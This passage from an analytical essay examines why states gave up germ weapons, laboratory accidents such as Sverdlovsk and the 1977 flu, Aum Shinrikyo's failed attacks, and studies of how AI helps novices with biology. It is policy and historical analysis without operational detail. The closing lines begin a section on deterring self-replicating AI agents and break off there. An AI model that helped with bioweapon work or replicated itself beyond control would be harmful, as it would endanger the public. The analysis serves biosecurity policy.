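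A state that vaccinated all its citizens could therefore still lose its harvests and wildlife, and S would stay high. That makes one-sided protection much less dangerous than with a human virus, as long as governments understand that they would still be exposed. A secret programme to develop countermeasures could undermine that understanding at home and cause suspicion abroad. Kalra and colleagues would keep countermeasures only as a limited fallback. The reason given in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is that health and environmental measures can limit the harm done by people who break the rules on other dangerous technologies, but might not do so after a release of mirror organisms.

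## Whether states gave up germ weapons because they could not control them

If governments fear weapons they cannot control, there should be evidence of it in the historical record. About two dozen countries have run biological weapons programmes since 1900, and most have ended them. One possible reason is fear that the weapons would harm their own side, but there are others, and each should have left a different pattern in the record.

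| Possible reason for restraint | Who should hold back | What they should give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blowback | Any state that an epidemic could reach | Contagious diseases, but not anthrax |
| Nuclear weapons are enough | Nuclear powers | All germ weapons |
| Germ weapons are of little military use | Nearly everyone | Whatever is too slow or unpredictable, contagious or not |
| A taboo against using disease | Nearly everyone | All germ weapons, even useful ones |

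### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. On the face of it, the United States was giving up these weapons because nobody could control them.

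The government's private reasons were broader. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, summarised the choices for senior officials. They called germ weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area, and also unreliable and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would be slow, because the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver its own germs and then wait for people to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility".

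The staff were just as doubtful about deterrence. They thought a secret germ attack could kill a large part of the American population, but that the government would probably never identify the attackers and might not even recognise the attack. They saw nothing the United States could do about it beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Curran and Eyal also conclude that a state gains nothing by keeping germ weapons to retaliate against a germ attack, but their reason is blowback, while the officials of 1969 mainly cited delay and uncertainty.

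Officials considered whether to keep a full arsenal, keep only the incapacitating agents, continue research on both attack and defence, or limit research to defence. Every agency supported the last option except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

Scientists had also been pressing the Nixon administration to give up germ weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes how the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent studies of the weapons' high risks and limited uses to Henry Kissinger, his former colleague and now Nixon's national security adviser. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, passed on a scientific panel's recommendation to renounce the weapons and destroy the stocks.

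### Bombs, cheap germs and Vietnam

Jonathan Tucker, who wrote a detailed history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), did not think Nixon's public explanation was complete. At least three other reasons may have contributed.

Nuclear weapons may have made germ weapons unnecessary. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether the United States should keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that he would never use them, and added, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Cross and Carus point out that Britain and France had also given up germ weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

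The United States also had an interest in discouraging cheap weapons of mass destruction. If a superpower has 1,000 units of destructive power and a small state has 5, germ weapons that add 50 to each would cut the superpower's advantage from 200 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The superpower would therefore be better off if neither had them. Tucker found this motive plausible in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's *The Biology of Doom* in Issues in Science and Technology. On this view, Nixon wanted other countries to believe that germ weapons were not worth the effort, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. His campaign would then have resembled the one Curran and Eyal propose, except that he had reason to doubt his own message.

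The third possible reason is the Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and toxic herbicides. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the policy review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the day after the announcement that President Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved this because Johnson lacked the confidence of the public and of foreign leaders.

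Comparing germ weapons with chemical weapons helps to separate these motives. The same review covered both, but for chemicals Nixon promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first, and he kept a stock for retaliation. Protest can't easily explain the difference, because much of it was about chemicals. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. Having nuclear weapons can't easily explain it either, since some officials argued that they were enough to deter gas attacks too.

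Gas had a clearer military use, however. It works quickly, and if an enemy used it first, American forces could reply in kind and make the enemy fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Germs could do nothing comparable on a battlefield. Nixon may well have wanted to give something up to please his critics, but he chose the weapon his advisers valued least.

### An arsenal that could not start an epidemic

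By the late 1960s the US Army had filled weapons with five microbes and two toxins (poisons made by living things). The microbes cause anthrax, tularemia, brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. People do not normally catch these diseases from one another, so Tucker called Nixon's warning about global epidemics a red herring. He also thought it was "demonstrably false" that the agents were unpredictable, because years of field trials had shown that they behaved fairly predictably in many kinds of weather.

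Tucker's conclusion is a little too strong. Mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis between horses and people, so an outbreak can spread even if people do not infect each other directly. Field trials also cannot show how many people in a real city would fall ill, or how quickly doctors would respond. But he is right that this arsenal was very unlikely to cause a pandemic that spread back to the United States.

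A weapon can be "uncontrollable" because it is hard to aim or because it keeps spreading after it reaches its target. In the earlier inequality, bad aim lowers B, the expected gain from an attack, while continued spread raises S, the blowback. The weapons American officials gave up in 1969 had an S close to zero, so the decision is good evidence that B was low but almost no evidence that fear of a returning epidemic can make a state disarm.

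### A treaty without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But it did not ban making them, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation, so in practice it was mostly a promise not to use them first. The United States signed it that year but did not ratify it until 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, goes much further. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, for instance, but not tonnes of it for bombs. Members also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons before Nixon's decision, and the decision allowed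 the United States to support one.

The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors to check compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspections, and Western governments had little reason to insist on them if the weapon was nearly worthless. Cross and Carus observe that states readily sign agreements outlawing weapons that seem useless, particularly when signing brings diplomatic credit.

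In the 1990s, after the discovery of large secret programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq, governments began negotiating a protocol to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the draft provided for visits to randomly chosen sites that governments had declared, and for short-notice investigations of any suspected site. Most delegations were willing to continue from this text, but the new administration of George W. Bush found 37 serious problems with it. American officials argued that it would fail to catch violators, create a false sense of security and burden American drug companies.

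The first objection has some force. If a country declares 100 sites and inspectors visit seven each year, the chance that they visit a particular site within ten years is about 52%. If they recognise a disguised weapons project only one time in five, the chance of catching it in that period is about 13%. These visits would miss any project at an undeclared site. Short-notice investigations were meant to deal with that, but somebody would have to know where to look.

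Even so, 13% may deter a government that gains little from cheating. The United States nevertheless withdrew from the talks on 25 July 2001. Other countries considered continuing without it but quickly dropped the idea, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. That November John Bolton, an American official, accused six states of violating the convention or, if they were not members, of seeking the weapons it bans. His government believed that cheating was common and that the proposed inspections would not reveal it.

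The Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify compliance, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). It also has no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Guterres was addressing a working group that members set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. He said the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop.

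Some proposals would give the group even more to cover. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also deal with threats to farming and equipment, since living things can damage both. Covering more kinds of threat would mean watching more laboratories, and governments have not agreed on how to watch the existing ones. They would much more easily accept a body that assesses new science, because it would not have to enter anyone's laboratories. Such a body could warn members about new dangers but would not identify who was cheating.

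### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Its programme began in 1928 and lasted for more than six decades. In the early 1970s, around the time the treaty was agreed, the government created Biopreparat, which did weapons work under the cover of a civilian drug industry. According to Cross and Carus, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, while most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100.

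The Soviet arsenal, unlike the American one, included contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, described the Soviet program in his memoir *Biohazard*. He wrote that Soviet commanders saw a military opportunity when the World Health Organization announced the end of smallpox in 1980 and countries stopped vaccinating, because people would gradually lose their protection.

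Alibek's account suggests that Soviet planners considered the risk of infecting their own side. They intended contagious diseases for distant targets, above all the United States, and preferred agents that do not spread between people for targets nearer to Soviet troops. But distance gives only temporary protection from a contagious disease, and the Soviet Union was ending routine smallpox vaccination, which made its own people more vulnerable.

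The plans make more sense for a total war. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from releasing smallpox and would normally lose 50 to blowback. If a nuclear war has already destroyed nine tenths of what an epidemic could harm, the expected blowback falls to 5. The enemy may also have no punishment left to threaten, and the attacker's gain would then exceed the total expected loss. American officials had considered this possibility in 1969, and the National Security Council staff called Soviet use of germs during or after a nuclear exchange "a credible but tenuous threat".

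Soviet planners may have accepted the danger that germ weapons posed to their own country, or they may never have seriously examined it. Much of the public evidence comes from former insiders such as Alibek, who may have exaggerated or may not have known the military's plans. Cross and Carus report that historians know so little about Soviet doctrine that they question whether the armed forces had one for using germs on the battlefield.

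Mistrust of the United States is another possible reason for the programme. Nixon's decision allowed research for defence, including work on offensive methods where defenders needed to understand them, and some of this research stayed secret. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably encouraged the Soviet programme, and that they helped convince the Soviets that the United States had never really stopped. But the revelations cannot explain why Biopreparat began, because it was already operating by 1975.

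Ambitious scientists helped drive the Soviet programme. Alibek credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, with persuading the government that it needed modern molecular biology for weapons. The argument also brought money to a science that Soviet leaders had held back for decades. Cross and Carus likewise attribute the few large military programmes, including the American one, mainly to domestic bureaucratic and political pressures combined with fear of foreign enemies.

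The Soviet case is a serious problem for two of the explanations in the table. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still wanted smallpox, so a nuclear arsenal does not always make germ weapons seem unnecessary. The risk of blowback did not stop it from developing a contagious weapon either. It never used smallpox or plague in war, but fear of nuclear retaliation would have held it back anyway, so the case does not show whether fear of blowback can prevent use.

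The Soviet arsenal did not deter anyone because it was secret. American intelligence greatly underestimated its size, which a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the country's worst intelligence failure of the Cold War. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening and persuasive, but hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew what this arsenal could do.

### How many states wanted germ weapons

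The Soviet programme was also very unusual. Of 44 suspected programmes, Seth Carus counted 23 as actual or probable, which means only about one country in eight worldwide had one. Cross and Carus find that no more than ten were active at once. More than 100 countries could probably have built germ weapons by 1993, so most of those able to build them did not.

Cross and Carus counted the programmes they believe existed and found that the number peaked in the late 1970s, just after the convention came into force. Koblentz reported a seemingly conflicting rise after 1972, but he was counting states suspected of having programmes. Intelligence agencies often overestimate some programmes and underestimate others. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and knew almost nothing about the size of Japan's.

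Most germ weapons programmes were small and short-lived, and did not produce effective weapons. After 1945, many belonged to intelligence services that wanted to assassinate opponents. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the ability to spread germs over large areas.

Cross and Carus conclude that states lost interest in biological weapons mainly because the weapons were not useful. They cite how rarely anyone has used them. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, which included dropping plague-infected fleas on towns, were the only large-scale use. Other uses produced few or no results.

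Lack of use can't by itself show that germ weapons were useless, because a strong taboo or fear of blowback would also keep a useful weapon out of war. Cross and Carus's argument that states would have used the weapons if they had been useful is therefore partly circular. The American documents are better evidence because officials who could speak freely explained in them why they saw little value in the weapons. Few other governments have published anything comparable.

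Some programmes also ended for reasons unrelated to the weapons. The programmes in Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq stopped largely because the governments behind them fell or changed. A new government may abandon a programme because it belonged to the old one, without judging whether germs can be controlled.

Nuclear weapons are an even weaker explanation for why states outside the West gave up germ weapons. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons, had offensive biological programmes. It had weaker suspicions about Iran and China. Cross and Carus note that even if all four had programmes, the number would be low by historical standards, and they see no sign that recent advances in biology have increased it. But they could easily have missed a small programme, since they also say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect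 one.

### Whether a taboo held states back

Perhaps states have shown little interest in germ weapons because people find the deliberate use of disease disgusting. Cross and Carus name the political scientist Michelle Bentley as the best advocate of the view that a taboo explains this lack of interest. Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, also gives innate human revulsion as one reason the weapons have rarely been used. He had argued earlier that this revulsion comes from an aversion to poison and disease, and from the weapons' tendency to kill civilians more easily than soldiers. Attempts to outlaw toxic weapons go back to the Middle Ages.

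Regis disagreed, arguing that death from an infection is no more painful than death from a bullet or a bomb. That may be true, but people can hold a taboo without a consistent argument for it. The secrecy of the programmes is good evidence that the taboo exists. A government that expected no objections would have less reason to hide its weapons, although it would still want to keep enemies from preparing vaccines.

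Cross and Carus accept that norms against germ weapons matter, but think the weapons' usefulness matters more. They argue that these norms have been increasingly challenged without a matching increase in the number of programmes. This gives their view some support, but the norms may not have weakened enough to make a difference.

Chemical weapons are a better test of whether a taboo explains the restraint. They provoke much of the same disgust as germ weapons, and the Geneva Protocol banned the use of both. Yet Iraq used gas repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s, when it helped to stop mass infantry attacks. Iraq later filled missile warheads with germs but never fired them. The taboo did not hold when gas was useful, which suggests that it supports restraint but is not the main cause.

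Stigma may still be an important support for restraint. Regis called Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, thought that many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had gone on treating them as legitimate. Nobody can test this directly, but Tucker's view fits the small number of programmes at least as well as Regis's does. A government may give up a weapon to avoid disgrace if it sees only a slight advantage in keeping it, even if it would accept the same disgrace to keep a weapon it really needed.

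### Weather as a weapon

Governments have also renounced weather modification as a weapon, which would be hard to control too. From 1967 to 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping extra rain would turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The Pentagon could not measure precisely how much rain this added. After the operation became public, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty against using the environment as a weapon, and governments began signing it in 1977.

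The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile changes to natural processes, such as causing earthquakes or redirecting hurricanes, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors, and its members take complaints to the Security Council. But it bans only hostile use, so members may still research and develop the techniques.

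When states gave up weather weapons by treaty, nobody knew how to redirect a hurricane, and the weather modification that armies had tried was feeble. A redirected hurricane might also have hit the wrong country. The treaty therefore can't show whether states renounced these weapons because they couldn't control them or because they were useless.

The treaty bans only effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, so a government may still cause a little extra rain over a small area for a few days. This let the superpowers keep modest techniques that somebody might want while banning disasters that nobody could yet cause. Supporters of a ban on mirror bacteria can take some encouragement from this, because governments renounced a dangerous technology before anyone had it. But the treaty has hardly been tested, because nobody has yet found a way to do most of what it forbids.

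### What states chose not to build

Low military value explains why states gave up germ weapons better than any other single reason. It fits the American documents, the difference between gas and germs, and the failure of many small programmes. Nuclear weapons made germs seem even less necessary to the American, British and French governments, though not to the Soviet government. The taboo probably made a weapon of doubtful value easier to give up and more embarrassing to keep.

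The weapons that states never chose are better evidence that they feared blowback than the weapons they gave up. After more than 25 years of work, the United States had seven agents in its arsenal, none of which spread easily from person to person. The germs and toxins in Iraq's missile warheads did not spread between people either. Assassins have almost always used toxins, which cannot multiply. Koblentz lists the danger of infecting friendly forces among the main drawbacks of biological weapons, but an attacker can avoid most of that danger by choosing an agent that isn't contagious.

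Regis rejected blowback as an explanation for why states have not used germ weapons, arguing that bombers and missiles can release them far from home. His argument works for anthrax, but a contagious disease can spread back from any distance. It therefore helps explain why blowback had little influence on the arsenals that most states built.

Japan and the Soviet Union are the main exceptions. In 1942 Japanese troops advanced into a part of China that Japanese forces had contaminated. According to the historian Sheldon Harris, a captured Japanese soldier reported that more than 10,000 of the troops fell ill and over 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. Japan still kept its programme going until 1945. The Soviet Union had no such wartime disaster, but it kept preparing smallpox as a weapon despite having decades to consider the danger.

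Governments that want to rely on self-deterrence against a pandemic pathogen therefore have few past cases to judge by. Most states avoided contagious weapons, as they would if they feared blowback, but they also had safer germs to choose from and little need for germ weapons of any kind. Of the two states that wanted contagious weapons, one used them close to its own soldiers and the other kept them for a war in which it might have had little left to lose.

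## Whether threats reach accidents and non-state groups

A state that would never use a contagious pathogen can still release one by mistake. Since nobody decides to have an accident, a threat can at most make the people who hold the pathogen more careful.

More care would make accidents and outbreaks less likely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, in which procedural errors by staff accounted for 69%. Routine testing of staff is one fairly simple precaution. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a laboratory where one worker had caught a virus like the early form of Covid-19. Without routine testing, an outbreak of at least 50 cases followed 42% of the time. Weekly testing cut that to between 20% and 30%,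 depending on the quality of the tests and how quickly infected workers isolated. Such testing is not standard practice in high-containment laboratories, perhaps because managers think their existing precautions are enough.

A threat could persuade laboratories to take a precaution, but the penalty needed depends on whether it punishes outbreaks or skipped precautions. Suppose that a precaution costs a laboratory 1 unit a year and halves its yearly chance of causing an outbreak, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would be worth its cost only if the penalty for an outbreak exceeded 1,000 units, or 10,000 if investigators traced only one outbreak in ten. But if inspectors had an even chance each year of catching a laboratory that skipped the precaution, a fine of just over 2 units would be enough.

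Heavy penalties for accidents also give people a reason to hide them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) collected 71 incidents, most of them accidents. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funding and governments fear for their reputations. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents.

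### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The Soviet Union had an especially strong reason to hide the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, because admitting the accident would have meant admitting to an illegal weapons programme. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers at the military facility had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. In early April 1979 somebody removed a filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the houses nearby.

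Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article reported as many as a thousand. Nobody can settle the number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, falsified the dates of early cases and had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed to support the story. The government kept to this story until Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

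The Biological Weapons Convention did not prevent the accident and probably encouraged the cover-up. The outbreak ended within weeks because anthrax does not spread between people. If the same vent had released smallpox, the cover-up might have left other countries too little time to respond.

### The influenza of 1977

An influenza virus spread around the world in 1977 after what was probably a human mistake. In May, scientists in northeastern China isolated a strain of H1N1, which had disappeared twenty years earlier. The Soviet Union reported it to the World Health Organization later that year. The strain was almost identical to ones from around 1950, although flu viruses normally change every year, so somebody had almost certainly kept it in a freezer. Most people over 26 had some immunity from when H1N1 had circulated before. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total,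 fell ill in nine days.

Estimates of deaths from the 1977 flu vary widely. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) cites a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, lower than for ordinary seasonal flu. Applied to the world population of about 4.2 billion, that rate would mean fewer than 210,000 deaths, but it comes from American records and may not fit other countries.

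How the virus got out is also still disputed. Dhawan and colleagues attribute it to an accident during laboratory work. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely than a single laboratory accident, because nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time. They also report that a leading Chinese virologist privately blamed trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. They consider a deliberate release unlikely but cannot completely rule it out. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* leaves open both a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial.

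If the epidemic came from a vaccine trial, the people responsible were trying to protect others. A swine flu outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had killed one soldier and alarmed governments, which renewed interest in H1N1 vaccines. A threat of punishment would have done little to deter them, since they didn't expect to start an epidemic. Nobody seemed eager to punish them afterwards. Dhawan and colleagues report that Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues.

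### Many laboratories over many years

A small risk at one laboratory becomes a large one across many laboratories and years. If each of N laboratories has a yearly chance r of a release, the chance of at least one release in Y years is

1 − (1 − r)^(N × Y)

With ten laboratories, each with a 0.2% chance of a release per year, the chance of at least one release in 30 years is about 45%. The figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that releases are independent. Real laboratories may share faulty equipment or bad habits, which would cause releases to cluster. The chance of at least one would then be lower than 45%, but several could happen together.

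The 0.2% comes from *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014), which divides four infections that American laboratories had failed to detect or report by 2,044 laboratory-years of work. Klotz and Sylvester think this rate is too low because the laboratory-years include work at other safety levels. With only four cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, which would put the 30-year figure between 15% and 78%.

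Other estimates differ even more. The US Department of Homeland Security first calculated a 70% chance that a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas would cause an infection outside its walls within 50 years. It later cut this to 0.11%, but a National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for relying on over-optimistic estimates of human error. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. The next table applies each estimate to the same ten laboratories.

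| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly chance per laboratory | Ten laboratories over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | Unnoticed or unreported infection of a worker | 0.2% | 45% |
| Homeland Security, first | Escape of a livestock virus | 2.4% | Over 99% |
| Homeland Security, revised | Escape of a livestock virus | 0.002% | 0.7% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | 0.01–0.1% | 3–26% |

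The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did some of these experiments, argued that with his precautions a laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. No safety record could support that figure, because human error alone must be far more common. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a more moderate estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, that all such research in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic by accident.

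Part of the disagreement arises because some estimates count escapes and others count pandemics, and most escapes do not start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an infected worker would start one at between 1% and 30%. If that chance is 10%, the 45% chance of a release becomes about a 6% chance of a pandemic.

This matters for any plan to deter attacks by stockpiling contagious pathogens. If ten states each kept one such laboratory at the 0.2% rate, the chance of a release would be about 2% every year. To do more good than harm, their stockpiles would have to cut the yearly chance of an equally harmful attack by more than 2 percentage points, and the earlier two-move game suggests that they would prevent very few attacks.

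### A group that wants the disease to spread

A group that wants mass death has no reason to fear blowback, so S is zero in the inequality B < pC + S, and further spread may even add to its gain, B. If its members expect to die anyway, punishment matters little to them, so C is also low. In the first section's contagious pathogen case, reducing C from 100 to 10 and S to zero, with p still at 0.3, lowers the total restraint from 80 to 3, which is less than the gain of 10.

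People who had studied both the technologies and deterrence told Geis and Hailes that individuals would be hardest to deter and states easiest. But they thought a catastrophic biological attack was most likely to come from a group. A group can have more money and skill than an individual, and it usually has less of a reputation to protect than a state.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to this description. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how it grew from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

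In 1990 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo drove trucks around Tokyo, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. In 1993 they tried again with the toxin and with anthrax. None of these attacks is known to have harmed anyone. Neither agent is contagious, but the danger of contagion apparently did not deter the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 1999 account of the cult, reports that he also took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire in 1993, hoping to bring back Ebola.

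The cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain of either microbe. The head of its biological programme had trained in virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult released its first product even though mice had shown no ill effects from it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult leaders in prison, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

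Threats did have some effect on Aum. It apparently avoided ordering microbes from legitimate collections because the police might trace the orders, which probably helps explain why it ended up with useless ones. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it started again in 1992.

The authorities then missed their best chance to stop the cult. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that neighbours of the cult's headquarters made 41 complaints about a foul smell on 30 June 1993 and 118 the next day. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious danger outside. According to Bleek, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. He thinks the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. So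 the fear of getting caught could delay even a group that wanted to end the world, but it did not change the group's aims.

### How rare such attackers are, and what AI changes

Few terrorists have tried to use disease. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), al-Qaeda tried to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan but carried out the effort poorly and failed. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

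The record is reassuring about the past, but it comes from a period when few people had the necessary skills. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would start a pandemic if they could. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.0008. If better tools gave the ability to one person in 1,000, the expected number would rise a hundredfold to 0.08, even if the number of people willing to start a pandemic stayed the same.

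AI could be such a tool, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give.

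Laboratory work has proved harder for AI to help with. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory tasks. The models of mid-2025 did not help them as much as expected. Many people took this as a sign that the need for practical skill still protects us. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which removes one obstacle, but beginners would still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

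*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never a good safeguard, because some kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. However, MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient, despite warnings from AI companies' leaders.

Trained scientists may need watching more than beginners do, because they already have the practical skill that Aum lacked. Even modest help could matter more to a scientist than a great deal of help would to a beginner. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them although no law required it to.

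On balance, AI has clearly made the necessary knowledge easier to get, and lack of practical skill now looks like a weaker barrier than the 2025 trial suggested. None of this evidence measures how many people want to cause a pandemic.

### Governments, accomplices and access

Governments could hold each other responsible for whatever leaves their territory. A state that expects to be held responsible for an escape has a reason to inspect its laboratories and watch its extremists, and since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required all states to have laws against non-state groups acquiring biological weapons. This approach works best with careless governments. But other governments must first establish where a release came from, and they still haven't done that for the 1977 flu after nearly fifty years. Holding a government responsible also does little if it is too weak to police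 its own territory or fails to notice the threat, as Japan did with Aum despite having a capable police force and samples from the group's roof.

Groups also depend on people who have more to lose than their leaders do. Geis and Hailes suggest influencing a group's recruits and the societies that shelter it. Suppose a plot needs five helpers, and each has a 20% chance of losing their nerve and going to the police. The chance that at least one reports the plot is 67%. If AI could replace three of the five, that chance would fall to 36%, and for a lone attacker with no helpers it would be zero.

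Aum shows how a group can protect itself from this. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the attacks, and their earlier crimes made it dangerous for them to leave. Many of the ordinary members who staffed its weapons facilities probably did not know what they were helping to make, so they had no reason to go to the police. Bleek advises responding firmly to a group's first, smaller crimes, before its members have so much to hide.

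Restricting access reduces more of the danger from groups and individuals than threats do, because it works on people who do not care about punishment. In Paxton's collection, Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend it for non-state attackers for this reason, and would keep deterrence for states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a similar division in a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually make or buy what it needs.

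Access controls are weakest against people who already have access. Manheim and Lewis point out that the anthrax letters of 2001 were possible only because a research laboratory had provided both the samples and the training. Gounder describes gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders that outsiders could exploit.

Having fewer laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens would reduce the risk from insiders, thieves and accidents. Going from ten to five would cut the chance of a release over 30 years from 45% to 26%. This would work even if nobody believed a threat. It would also leave fewer places to develop vaccines, so governments would have to decide which of the ten they could do without.

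## Whether a replicating AI agent can be deterred

A pathogen can't understand a threat, so threats can influence only the people who handle it. A replicating AI agent might understand one, so a government could try to deter either the agent itself or whoever might release it.

The best record of how people behave with self-copying software comes from computer worms, which spread from one machine to another on their own.

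### NotPetya

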